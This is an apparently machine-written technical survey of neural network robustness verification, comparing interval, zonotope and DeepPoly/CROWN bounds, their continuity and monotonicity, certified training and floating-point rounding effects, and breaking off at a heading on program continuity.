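# Continuity and sensitivity of abstractions in robustness verification

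## Robustness certificates and the bounds they rest on

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Robustness verification means trying to prove mathematically that this prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. The field exists because researchers found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify an image. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples.

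The standard version of the problem fixes an input x, its class y and a radius ε, and considers every input x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. This set is a cube, called the ball of radius ε around x in the maximum norm (ℓ∞). For a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the ball contains every image made by brightening or darkening each pixel independently by up to 0.1. The network is robust at x if it predicts y for every input in the ball.

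Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, put this as a condition on margins. The margin of class y over another class i is the score of y minus the score of i, and the network predicts y as long as all these margins are positive. Write θ for the network's weights and biases, and f_θ(x′)_i for the score of class i at x′. The worst-case margin is then

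m(x, ε, θ) = min [ f_θ(x′)_y − f_θ(x′)_i ], over all x′ in the ball and all classes i ≠ y,

and the network is robust at x exactly when m is positive. A certificate is a proof of this. In practice it consists of a positive number that m provably cannot fall below.

Attacking a network cannot replace a proof of robustness, because an attack can miss inputs that the network misclassifies. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back into the ball of allowed perturbations whenever it leaves. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. PGD ran for 200 steps, with ten random restarts, on an image of an eight at ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image found as an eight.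 Exhaustive search then found another image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

Computing m exactly would make bounds unnecessary, but for networks of ReLU units (each of which takes a number v and outputs max(v, 0)) the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exact solver Reluplex can need several hours for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. The paper's approximate method, CROWN, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

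### Abstractions and soundness

Approximate methods of this kind replace the true set of values in the network with a simpler set that contains it. An abstraction is a computable description of the simpler set, such as one interval for each unit or a system of linear inequalities. The calculation starts from the ball and goes through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it produces a description that covers every output the layer can give for inputs in the previous set.

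Bounds are sound if they contain every value that can occur. Soundness carries over from layer to layer, so it is enough to check each type of layer once. For neural networks, these abstractions are commonly called convex relaxations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the consequence of soundness as a theorem: if a sound relaxation proves all margins positive, the original network is certified on the whole ball. The converse does not hold, because a lower bound of −1 on the margin is compatible with a true worst case of −1 or +5. A failed certificate therefore does not determine whether the network is robust.

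ReLU networks alternate between affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus a constant, and ReLU layers. Linear inequalities pass through an affine layer without loss of precision. They also pass through a ReLU without loss if its input bounds l and u lie on the same side of zero, because the ReLU then either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Verification researchers call such a unit stable. An unstable ReLU has l < 0 < u, so its graph bends within that range and no single linear equation describes it there. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) notes that all over-approximation in DeepPoly, one of the abstractions below, originates at these units.

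### Five rules for an unstable ReLU

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) presents the main abstractions in a common notation. Let v be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l ≤ v ≤ u, and let r be its output.

- IBP (interval bound propagation, also called Box) uses 0 ≤ r ≤ u. It stores one lower and one upper number per unit and nothing else. At an affine layer it picks, for each term of the sum, whichever endpoint makes the total smallest or largest, as if the units could all reach those endpoints at once.
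- hBox uses the same interval, 0 ≤ r ≤ u, but keeps the exact equations for affine layers and stable ReLUs.
- DeepZ uses two parallel lines, λv ≤ r ≤ λv − λl, with slope λ = u/(u − l). The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and the lower one passes through the origin. The resulting sets are zonotopes, the shapes that an affine map can make out of a cube.
- DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, has the upper line of DeepZ. Its lower line is r ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u, and r ≥ v otherwise, so the lower slope is either 0 or 1.
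- CROWN-IBP (R) applies the DeepPoly rule but takes l and u for the hidden layers from IBP. Only the final bounds come from the full linear calculation.

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower edges give the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v. The triangle relaxation, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares with simpler ones, keeps both constraints but takes more computation. DeepPoly keeps only one, and in the CROWN paper Zhang and colleagues choose the one that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so they use slope 0 when u is smaller than −l. For l = −1 and u = 3, the rule gives slope 1 and an area of 2, compared with 3 for the DeepZ strip and 12 for the interval box.

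CROWN-IBP (R) saves time by using IBP to compute l and u. Full DeepPoly finds them by repeating its linear calculation for every unit of every hidden layer, and its running time grows with the square of the network's depth. With IBP, the growth is linear, but the result is less precise. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) points out that the input bounds determine whether a ReLU counts as stable and, if it does not, how much slack it adds.

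### Backsubstitution on a small network

The linear rules bound each unit in terms of the layer before it, but a certificate requires numerical bounds, which backsubstitution computes. It starts with the quantity of interest, written as a weighted sum of units in the previous layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. For an upper bound, it swaps the two lines. It repeats this backwards through the network until only the inputs remain, then substitutes the endpoints of their ranges.

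Jovanović and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the ReLU layer turns these into r₁ and r₂, and the outputs are z₁ = r₁ + r₂ and z₂ = r₁ − r₂. Both h₁ and h₂ range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. DeepZ has slope λ = 1/2, and its upper lines are r₁ ≤ h₁/2 + 1 and r₂ ≤ h₂/2 + 1. Hence

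z₁ ≤ h₁/2 + h₂/2 + 2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ has cancelled, and the true maximum of z₁ is 2. IBP cannot use the cancellation. It adds the maximum of r₁ to the maximum of r₂ and gets an upper bound of 4, although r₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and r₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

To turn the example into a certification problem, let the score of the correct class be z₁ + 1 and the score of its only rival be z₂. The margin is z₁ + 1 − z₂ = 2r₂ + 1, which is at least 1, so the network is robust on the whole square of inputs. The abstractions give the following results.

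| Abstraction | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 1 |
| IBP and hBox | 0 to 4 | −2 to 2 | 1 |
| DeepZ | −1 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −1 |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | 0 to 3 | −2 to 2 | 1 |
| DeepPoly, lower slope 1 | −2 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 |

(CROWN-IBP (R) agrees with DeepPoly here, since interval arithmetic already gives the exact ranges of h₁ and h₂.)

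The last column depends on bounding the margin directly. Bounding the two scores separately under IBP gives at least 1 for the correct class and at most 2 for the rival, so the lower bound on the margin is −1, which is too weak to certify robustness. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss of precision by merging the subtraction of the two scores into the last affine layer before computing any bounds.

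Crude intervals yield a certificate where DeepZ does not, because the lower line of DeepZ drops to −1 at the left end of the range, while a ReLU never outputs anything below 0. DeepPoly has two rows because the example is exactly at its switching point, −l = u. Jovanović and colleagues choose slope 0 in a tie, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 in the CROWN paper. Both choices are sound and leave the same area, but one gives a bound of 1 and the other a bound of −3. The following sections examine jumps of this kind.

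### How tight the bounds are

An abstraction is tighter when its bounds are closer to the exact range of values. Only a few pairs of abstractions can be provably ranked by tightness. For example, hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any network it certifies every input that IBP certifies. For most other pairs the evidence is empirical. Jovanović and colleagues took a convolutional network with ordinary training on the MNIST handwritten digits, tried to certify the test images at 100 different radii, and scored each abstraction by the area under the resulting curve. IBP scored 0.73, hBox 1.76, CROWN-IBP (R) 2.15, DeepZ 3.00 and DeepPoly 3.36.

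The paper repeats the measurement on seven more networks and describes the conclusions as consistent. The top and bottom of the ranking are consistent, with DeepPoly and DeepZ always in the top two places and IBP always last. The middle is less consistent, since hBox scored higher than CROWN-IBP (R) on three of the eight networks.

None of the eight networks was trained with bounds, which can reverse the order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST network on IBP bounds and then checked it at ε = 0.3 by several methods. IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test images, and CROWN failed to certify 65.26%. The small network above shows how this can happen. "Tighter" therefore means "tighter on most networks that were not trained on interval bounds".

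### Training against the worst case

A network with ordinary training is seldom robust, so people who want certificates usually change the training as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that nearly all such methods share:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(f_θ(x′), y), with the maximum over all x′ in the ball.

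L is the loss, typically the cross-entropy, which equals ln(1 + Σ exp(−margin of y over i)), where the sum is over all wrong classes i. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case margin, and training would require computing it millions of times.

At each step, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training input, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked input. Because the attack may miss the worst input, this minimises a lower bound on the inner maximum, the worst-case loss. The resulting networks tend to withstand attacks but are hard to certify. One MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained against PGD at ε = 0.3 classified 91.0% of the test images correctly under attack, but the best of their five abstractions could certify only 11.9%.

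Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Cross-entropy falls as the margins grow, so replacing the margins with sound lower bounds gives a value at least as large as the true worst-case loss. In the small example, the true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31, while DeepZ's margin bound of −1 gives about 1.31. Minimising the upper bound pushes the network towards weights for which the abstraction itself yields certificates. On the same MNIST architecture and at the same radius, even the least successful certified training in the comparison by Jovanović and colleagues reached 69.8%. More recent methods deliberately give up soundness during training. According to Balauca and colleagues, the leading ones artificially shrink the IBP bounds and combine them with adversarial training to regularise the network less. The final guarantee still holds, provided that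 the certificate for the finished network comes from sound bounds.

### The bound as a function of input, radius and weights

For a given input and class, an abstraction gives a lower bound B(x, ε, θ) on the worst-case margin m. Soundness means B ≤ m, and there is a certificate whenever B > 0. All three arguments affect B both directly, through the linear expressions, and indirectly, by shifting the input bounds l and u of every ReLU, which determine the lines that replace it. In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues note that their formula contains a term linear in the radius ε, but its other coefficients also depend on ε, so they find the largest certifiable radius by binary search instead of solving for it.

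Continuity of B in the input x and radius ε matters for certifying a finished network, while continuity in the weights θ matters for training. If B is continuous in x and ε and equals 0.5 at some image, there is also a certificate for all sufficiently similar images, and for a slightly larger radius. If B can jump, that value guarantees nothing about nearby images beyond what lies inside the certified ball. In training, gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps and relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights being a fair guide to the loss a short step away. This assumption fails at a jump in the weights. An abstraction can be continuous in one sense but not the other, so it is necessary to specify which is meant each time.

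The network itself never causes a jump, because its exact worst-case margin varies continuously with x, ε and θ. Each point of the ball can be written as x′ = x + εδ, where every coordinate of δ lies between −1 and 1, so the possible δ form a cube that does not depend on x, ε or θ. A ReLU network computes its scores with sums, products and max(v, 0), which are all continuous, so each margin is a continuous function of δ, x, ε and θ together. Because the cube is closed and bounded, a small enough change in x, ε and θ changes the margins by less than any chosen amount η > 0 at every δ simultaneously. The minimum over δ and the wrong classes then also changes by less than η, even though the input that attains it may jump from one corner of the ball to another.

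So m is continuous in the input, the radius and the weights for a fixed class y. It can still be steep, which is inconvenient in practice, because large weights turn small changes in the input into large changes in the scores. But since m cannot jump, any jump in B must come with an equal and opposite jump in the gap m − B, and that gap is due entirely to the abstraction.

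## Checking how the bounds respond to a small change of input

Once a network is trained, its weights θ are fixed, and we can check three things about the lower bound B(x, ε, θ): whether it is continuous in the input x, whether it is monotone (a smaller input region never gets looser bounds than a larger region that contains it), and how fast it falls as the radius ε grows. We can check all three by hand on very small networks. Numbers below without a named source are direct calculations from the rules of each abstraction, not published measurements.

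### Continuity

The network y = ReLU(x) + 1 has a single input x that ranges over [c − 1, c + 1], the ball of radius 1 around c. Balauca and colleagues use this network to illustrate DeepPoly's jump, but they vary a bias instead of the centre. When c is between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable, with input bounds l = c − 1 and u = c + 1. The ball then contains negative inputs, where the ReLU outputs 0, so the true minimum of y is 1.

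IBP finds this minimum exactly. DeepZ uses the lower line λx with slope λ = (c + 1)/2. The line is lowest at x = c − 1, which gives the bound 1 + (c + 1)(c − 1)/2 = (1 + c²)/2. DeepPoly uses r ≥ 0 when −l ≥ u, which here means c ≤ 0, and its bound is then 1. For c > 0 it uses r ≥ x, and the bound becomes 1 + (c − 1) = c.

| Centre c | True minimum | IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
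| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.50005 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) provides a check on the DeepZ value at c = 0. Its zonotope for a ReLU on [−1, 1] is centred at height 0.25. The slope of 1/2 and the thickness of the strip together extend the zonotope by 0.75 above and below that height, so its lowest point is −0.5, and adding 1 gives 0.5.

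Now suppose the property to prove is y > 0.4. DeepPoly proves it at c = 0 but fails at c = 0.01 and keeps failing until c exceeds 0.4. IBP and DeepZ prove it at every centre. The position of the jump depends on the tie rule. With slope 1 in a tie, as in the CROWN paper, DeepPoly already fails at c = 0 and succeeds at every c < 0.

For a unit in the first layer, let v be its input at the centre of the ball and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Then l = v − ε‖w‖₁ and u = v + ε‖w‖₁, so the switch happens at v = 0 whatever the radius is. In a network with one hidden layer, the switch changes the output bound by at most ε‖w‖₁ times the absolute value of the unit's outgoing weight. Jumps therefore shrink in proportion to the radius, but they are not always small in practice. If a unit takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input and its weights have an average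 absolute value of 0.03, then ‖w‖₁ ≈ 24, and at ε = 0.1 its lower line can drop by about 2.4.

CROWN-IBP (R) uses the same switching rule and has the same jump. hBox jumps for a different reason, as a network constructed by Jovanović and colleagues shows. Two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox treats the values of the two units as unrelated numbers between 0 and c + 1, so its lower bound is −(c + 1), which falls to −1.99 at c = 0.99. At c = 1 both ReLUs become stable, hBox switches to the exact equations, and the bound jumps to 0.

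IBP and DeepZ have no jumps on any ReLU network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that their output bounds are continuous in the weights and biases, and this already settles the question for the input. With the points of the ball again written as x + εδ, the first layer computes

W₁(x + εδ) + b₁ = (εW₁)δ + (W₁x + b₁).

Moving the centre of the input region is the same as changing the first-layer biases, and changing its radius is the same as rescaling the first-layer weights. For DeepZ, the points that need careful checking are those where a ReLU changes from unstable to stable. The slope λ tends to 1 as l rises to 0 and tends to 0 as u falls to 0. In both cases the two parallel bounding lines converge to the exact line for the stable ReLU.

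One way to repair DeepPoly is to run IBP as well and keep the higher of the two lower bounds. The higher bound is sound because both bounds are. In the example, it equals 1 at every centre, so the jump disappears.

Combining DeepPoly's bound with IBP's doesn't always remove the jump. Suppose we add two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x + 3), and let the output be ReLU(x) + 1 + ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x + 3), which leaves the function unchanged. The new units are stable, so DeepPoly treats them exactly and still gives 1 at c = 0 and 0.01 at c = 0.01. IBP cannot use the cancellation. At c = 0 it bounds each new unit between 2 and 4, which gives a lower bound of 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. DeepPoly's bound is higher at both centres, so the combined bound has the same jump. A continuous second bound removes a jump only if it is at least as high as DeepPoly's bound on both sides of the jump.

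The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines at every unstable ReLU, which removes the jumps. However, it requires a linear program for every bound, including l and u in the hidden layers. For a given v, the output r can lie anywhere between max(0, v) and the upper line, so r equals max(0, v) plus some fraction t of the distance between them. The upper line varies continuously with l and u, and δ and the fractions t range over a fixed cube. The minimum is therefore continuous for the same reason that the exact worst-case margin is.

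### Monotonicity

On the interval [−1, 1], DeepPoly gives y = ReLU(x) + 1 a lower bound of 1. If the interval shrinks to [−0.9, 1], −l = 0.9 is smaller than u = 1, so DeepPoly uses slope 1 for the lower bound on ReLU, and the lower bound on y falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The bound is looser on the smaller interval, although the true minimum is still 1. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) give a similar example for CROWN in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

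Even when a bound changes continuously with the input interval, shrinking the interval can loosen it. Half of ReLU(x) plus half of ReLU(−x) equals |x|/2, which is never negative. On [−1, 1], DeepZ uses slope 1/2 for both units, so the lower lines x/2 and −x/2 cancel and the lower bound is exactly 0. On [−0.9, 1], the slopes are 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 for ReLU(x) and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.474 for ReLU(−x). Half the sum of the lower lines is then about 0.0263x, which gives a lower bound of about −0.024 at x = −0.9. The bound loosens gradually, unlike DeepPoly's. On [−a, 1], the DeepZ bound is −a(1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which never falls below about −0.086 for a between 0 and 1.

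A certificate for a ball covers every input in it, so it also holds for every smaller ball inside, even if rerunning the analysis on the smaller ball fails. For example, DeepPoly's result on [−1, 1] also proves y ≥ 1 on [−0.9, 1]. Anyone who certifies many overlapping regions should therefore store the successful certificates and check whether one already contains the new region before running a new analysis.

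The same precaution is useful in branch and bound, the standard method for improving an inconclusive result, which splits the input region into pieces and bounds each separately. The bounds on the pieces are usually tighter than the bound on the whole region, but not always. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives the intuition that they will be tighter because linear functions approximate a function better on a smaller domain. On [−2, 1], however, DeepPoly gives y = ReLU(x) + 1 the lower bound 1. Cutting the interval in the middle produces [−2, −0.5], where the bound is still 1, and [−0.5, 1], where it is only 0.5. The verifier can avoid this loss by keeping, for each piece, the better of the newly computed bound and the bound for the region the piece came from.

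IBP always passes the monotonicity check. Suppose that the intervals entering a layer lie inside those from a larger region. An affine layer computes the lower end of each output from the lower ends of the inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of the inputs with negative weights. Narrowing the input intervals therefore cannot lower the lower end of an output and, by the same reasoning, cannot raise its upper end. A ReLU is an increasing function, so it also keeps the smaller interval inside the larger one. Applying this argument layer by layer shows that the output intervals for the smaller region lie inside those for the larger region. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022), a work on interval Fourier transforms, states the property more generally, for any expression evaluated with the rules of interval arithmetic.

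hBox is monotone as well, even though it has jumps. When the region shrinks, an unstable ReLU may become stable, and hBox then replaces the interval [0, u] with an exact equation. The values that satisfy this equation already lay inside the old interval. ReLUs that remain unstable get a smaller u. So every combination of values that hBox allows for the smaller region was also possible for the larger one.

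### The certified radius

Monotonicity has a direct consequence for the certified radius R(x), the largest radius up to which a method certifies the class y at x. Suppose that the image changes from x to x′ and that no pixel changes by more than d. Every ball around x′ with a radius below R(x) − d lies inside a ball around x with a radius below R(x). A monotone method certifies the larger ball and must therefore certify the smaller one. Hence R(x′) ≥ R(x) − d. Exchanging the two images gives

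|R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ d.

If every pixel moves by at most 0.02, the IBP radius changes by at most 0.02. This follows from monotonicity alone, so it also holds for the hBox radius, despite the jumps in hBox, and for the exact robustness radius.

DeepPoly's bound can jump when the input changes slightly. Take the property y > 0.4 for y = ReLU(x) + 1, on a ball with centre c and radius ε. When c ≤ 0, DeepPoly certifies every radius. When c > 0, its bound on a ball that contains 0 is 1 + c − ε, so the certified radius is c + 0.6. The certified radius therefore falls from infinity to just over 0.6 as c rises past 0. DeepZ's certified radius here is 0.6 + √(0.36 + c²), which is 1.2 at c = 0 and hardly changes nearby. In general, though, a continuous bound does not guarantee a continuous certified radius. If the bound dips as ε grows and later recovers, a tiny shift in the curve can determine whether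 the dip reaches the property's threshold, which makes the certified radius jump.

DeepPoly's lower bound can jump up as the radius of an input ball grows, even if the centre stays fixed. Consider the network y = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) + 1, which has two hidden layers, on the ball of radius ε around 0. If DeepPoly uses lower slope 0 in a tie, it bounds the output of the inner ReLU between 0 and ε, so the input of the outer ReLU lies between 1 − ε and 1. For ε < 2 this gives y ≥ 2 − ε. At ε = 2 the lower slope of the outer ReLU changes to 0, and the bound jumps from near 0 to 1. The network never outputs less than 1, so y > 0.4 always holds, but DeepPoly proves it for every radius below 1.6, fails from 1.6 up to 2, and succeeds again from 2 onwards.

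Non-monotonicity affects the binary search that Zhang and colleagues use to find the largest certifiable radius with CROWN. A search between 0 and 3.8 starts at 1.9, where the bound is 0.1 and the proof fails. It then tries only smaller radii and ends close to 1.6. The answer is sound, but DeepPoly could have certified a larger ball. With a monotone abstraction, failure at one radius implies failure at every larger one, so binary search finds the correct limit.

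### Growth with the radius

How much margin an image needs at a given radius depends on how quickly the bounds widen. For IBP, this follows from the absolute values of the weights. Let ρ be the list of half-widths (u − l)/2 of the units in a layer. The affine rule that Balauca and colleagues give for IBP multiplies ρ by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never makes an interval wider. The input half-widths all equal ε, so after n affine layers the half-widths are at most

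|Wₙ| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| (ε, …, ε).

Equality holds when every ReLU only receives non-negative values.

The absolute values can make this estimate very pessimistic. Suppose every affine layer has the matrix W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and no bias. Applying W twice multiplies both coordinates by 2, since (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. So after 2k layers the true half-width is 2^k ε, if all the ReLUs in between are active. IBP uses |W|, whose entries are all 1, so its half-widths double at every layer and reach 4^k ε.

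For the input (2, 1), with ε = 0.01 and ten layers (k = 5), the values at the centre stay positive throughout and the second output is 32. Its exact range is 31.68 to 32.32, while IBP gives 21.76 to 42.24. If the prediction depends on the second output being above 25, IBP cannot certify it, even though the exact range is well above 25.

DeepZ, hBox and DeepPoly all compute the exact range in this example. They lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, and every ReLU here is stable for all ε below 0.5, at any depth. Backsubstitution then expresses each margin as a linear function of the input. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

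The same happens around almost every input of any ReLU network once the radius is small enough. As ε shrinks to 0, the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input close in on the value of that input at the centre. If this value is not 0, l and u eventually have the same sign and the ReLU is stable. CROWN-IBP (R) also becomes exact, although its interval bounds may need a smaller radius to establish stability. IBP remains inexact. In the ten-layer example, its excess half-width is (4⁵ − 2⁵)ε = 992ε, however small ε is.

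How small the radius must be depends on the unit whose input is closest to 0 relative to the size of its weights. In a network with thousands of units, some will usually be unstable at radii of practical interest, and each unstable ReLU adds slack. For DeepZ, the height of the strip is −ul/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the input width u − l, with equality when −l = u. If an input is exactly at the bend of a ReLU, the slack is proportional to ε at every radius. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) + 1 with c = 0, the DeepZ lower bound is 1 − ε/2, while the true minimum is 1.

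Interval analysis, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, describes these cases by their order of convergence. Replacing each operation in a formula with its interval version produces the natural interval extension, which IBP computes for a network. This extension has first-order convergence, meaning the excess width is at most a constant times the width of the input region. A centred form can have a higher order of convergence. Its simplest version, the mean value extension, computes f(c) + F′(X)(X − c), where X is the input interval, c is its midpoint and F′(X) is an interval that contains every slope of f on X.

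For a worked comparison, take f(x) = x² − x on [1 − ε, 1 + ε].

| Radius ε | True range | Natural extension | Mean value extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 to 0.11 | −0.29 to 0.31 | −0.12 to 0.12 |
| 0.01 | −0.0099 to 0.0101 | −0.0299 to 0.0301 | −0.0102 to 0.0102 |

When the radius shrinks by a factor of 10, the excess at the lower end shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 for the natural extension and quadratically, from 0.03 to 0.0003, for the mean value extension. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) credits Krawczyk and Nickel (1982) with proving that the mean value extension converges quadratically if F′ is Lipschitz continuous, so that small intervals X give proportionally narrow intervals of slopes. It also cites Caprani and Madsen (1980) for the result that the extension is monotone if F′ is. The mean value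 extension, a classical centred form, can thus be both precise at small radii and monotone, a combination that DeepZ does not achieve.

ReLU networks meet the condition on slopes only away from the bends, where the slopes are constant and both the mean value extension and the linear abstractions are exact. At a ReLU's bend, the interval of its slopes is [0, 1] however small the ball is, so the quadratic guarantee no longer applies.

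In branch and bound, the order of convergence determines how quickly splitting tightens the bounds. If a verifier halves every side of the input region, a first-order method cuts its worst-case excess in half and a second-order method cuts it to a quarter. Halving every side of a region with 15 inputs produces 32,768 pieces, and graphics processors can manage tens of thousands, according to the α,β-CROWN tutorial. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so halving every side is infeasible. Boetius and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier splits on the state of individual hidden ReLUs, which makes the chosen ReLU stable on each side of the split.

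Branch and bound can eventually succeed even if its bounds are not monotone. The completeness proof by Boetius and colleagues requires convergent bounds, whose width tends to 0 as the region shrinks to a point. CROWN is not monotone, as its counterexample shows, but its bounds converge because they always lie inside those of a looser interval calculation that is monotone and Lipschitz continuous. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025), on validated solutions of differential equations, likewise requires its interval functions to be sound and convergent, and remarks that monotonicity "can often be avoided" in practice.

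### Rounding error

All these results assume that the network computes with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 lie about 10⁻⁶ apart. If the certified margin between two scores of this size is only 10⁻⁷, rounding can make the scores equal or reverse their order. Rounding can also affect the analysis. At DeepPoly's switching point, an error in the last digit of l or u determines which lower slope the program uses, so two computers may return very different bounds for the same ball.

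Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates of this kind. The certifier multiplies the radius by a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the margin can change with the input, and certifies an image if the margin is larger than the product. It uses none of the five abstractions. Its implementation is formally verified and uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors arise only in the network. For each of three image classifiers, the search still found 30 pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently although one input's certificate covers the other, and it stopped at that number.

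These false certificates had tiny Euclidean radii, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. A separate search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for the three models at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters when the network is trained normally and the certificate has some margin.

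Rounding error matters far more if someone has tampered with the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this leaves the function almost unchanged, and the accuracy dropped only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In floating-point arithmetic the large numbers produce large rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and an attack disproved 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

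Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can bound the real-number network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An interval computed with outward rounding contains the real-number result, but a graphics processor that adds the terms in a different order may produce a value outside it. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

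A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding makes the deployed network discontinuous, and its output can change by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs. Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved, and it lost few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the experiments used a separate implementation that is not formally verified. Accounting for rounding can lose many more certificates with linear bounds. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image models in 32-bit arithmetic.

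## Proving that a program's properties change little with its input

A ReLU network uses only continuous operations, but most programs also contain branches. An if statement can send two nearly equal inputs down different paths. Verifiers are also programs, and DeepPoly's jumps come from the branch that chooses its lower slope.

### Branches that agree at the boundary

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010), in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, presented an analysis that automatically determines whether a program computes a continuous function. They were thinking of programs that receive slightly wrong inputs, such as a controller that reads an unreliable sensor. A small program shows what such an analysis has to check:

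if x ≤ 2 then y := 3x else y := x + 4.

Each branch is continuous, so the output can jump only at x = 2, where the condition changes value. Both branches give 6 at that point, so the program is continuous. If we replace the 4 with a 5, the branches give 6 and 7 there, and moving the input from 2 to 2.001 raises the output from 6 to 7.001.

The same check detects DeepPoly's jump in the previous section's example, y = ReLU(x) + 1. When the ball is centred at 0, where DeepPoly switches between its two slopes, one slope gives a lower bound of 1 and the other gives 0.

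A continuous program's output can still change arbitrarily fast with its input. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) therefore defines a program as robust if changing its inputs by ε changes its outputs by at most Kε. The constant K may depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on its values. The exponential function is continuous but not robust, because its slope grows without limit.

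In the example with x + 4, K = 3 works because 3 is the steeper of the two slopes. Moving x from 1 to 4 raises y from 3 to 8. The part of the move below 2 adds 3 and the part above adds 2, for a total of 5, which is within the limit of 3 × 3 = 9. Sorting a list has K = 1 because, if every item changes by at most 1, the number in each position of the sorted list also changes by at most 1, even if items swap places.

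A function with such a constant is called Lipschitz continuous. A later overview, *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012), argues that many everyday programs are continuous or Lipschitz continuous, and describes its framework for proving this as "mostly-automatic".

### Allowing for rounding

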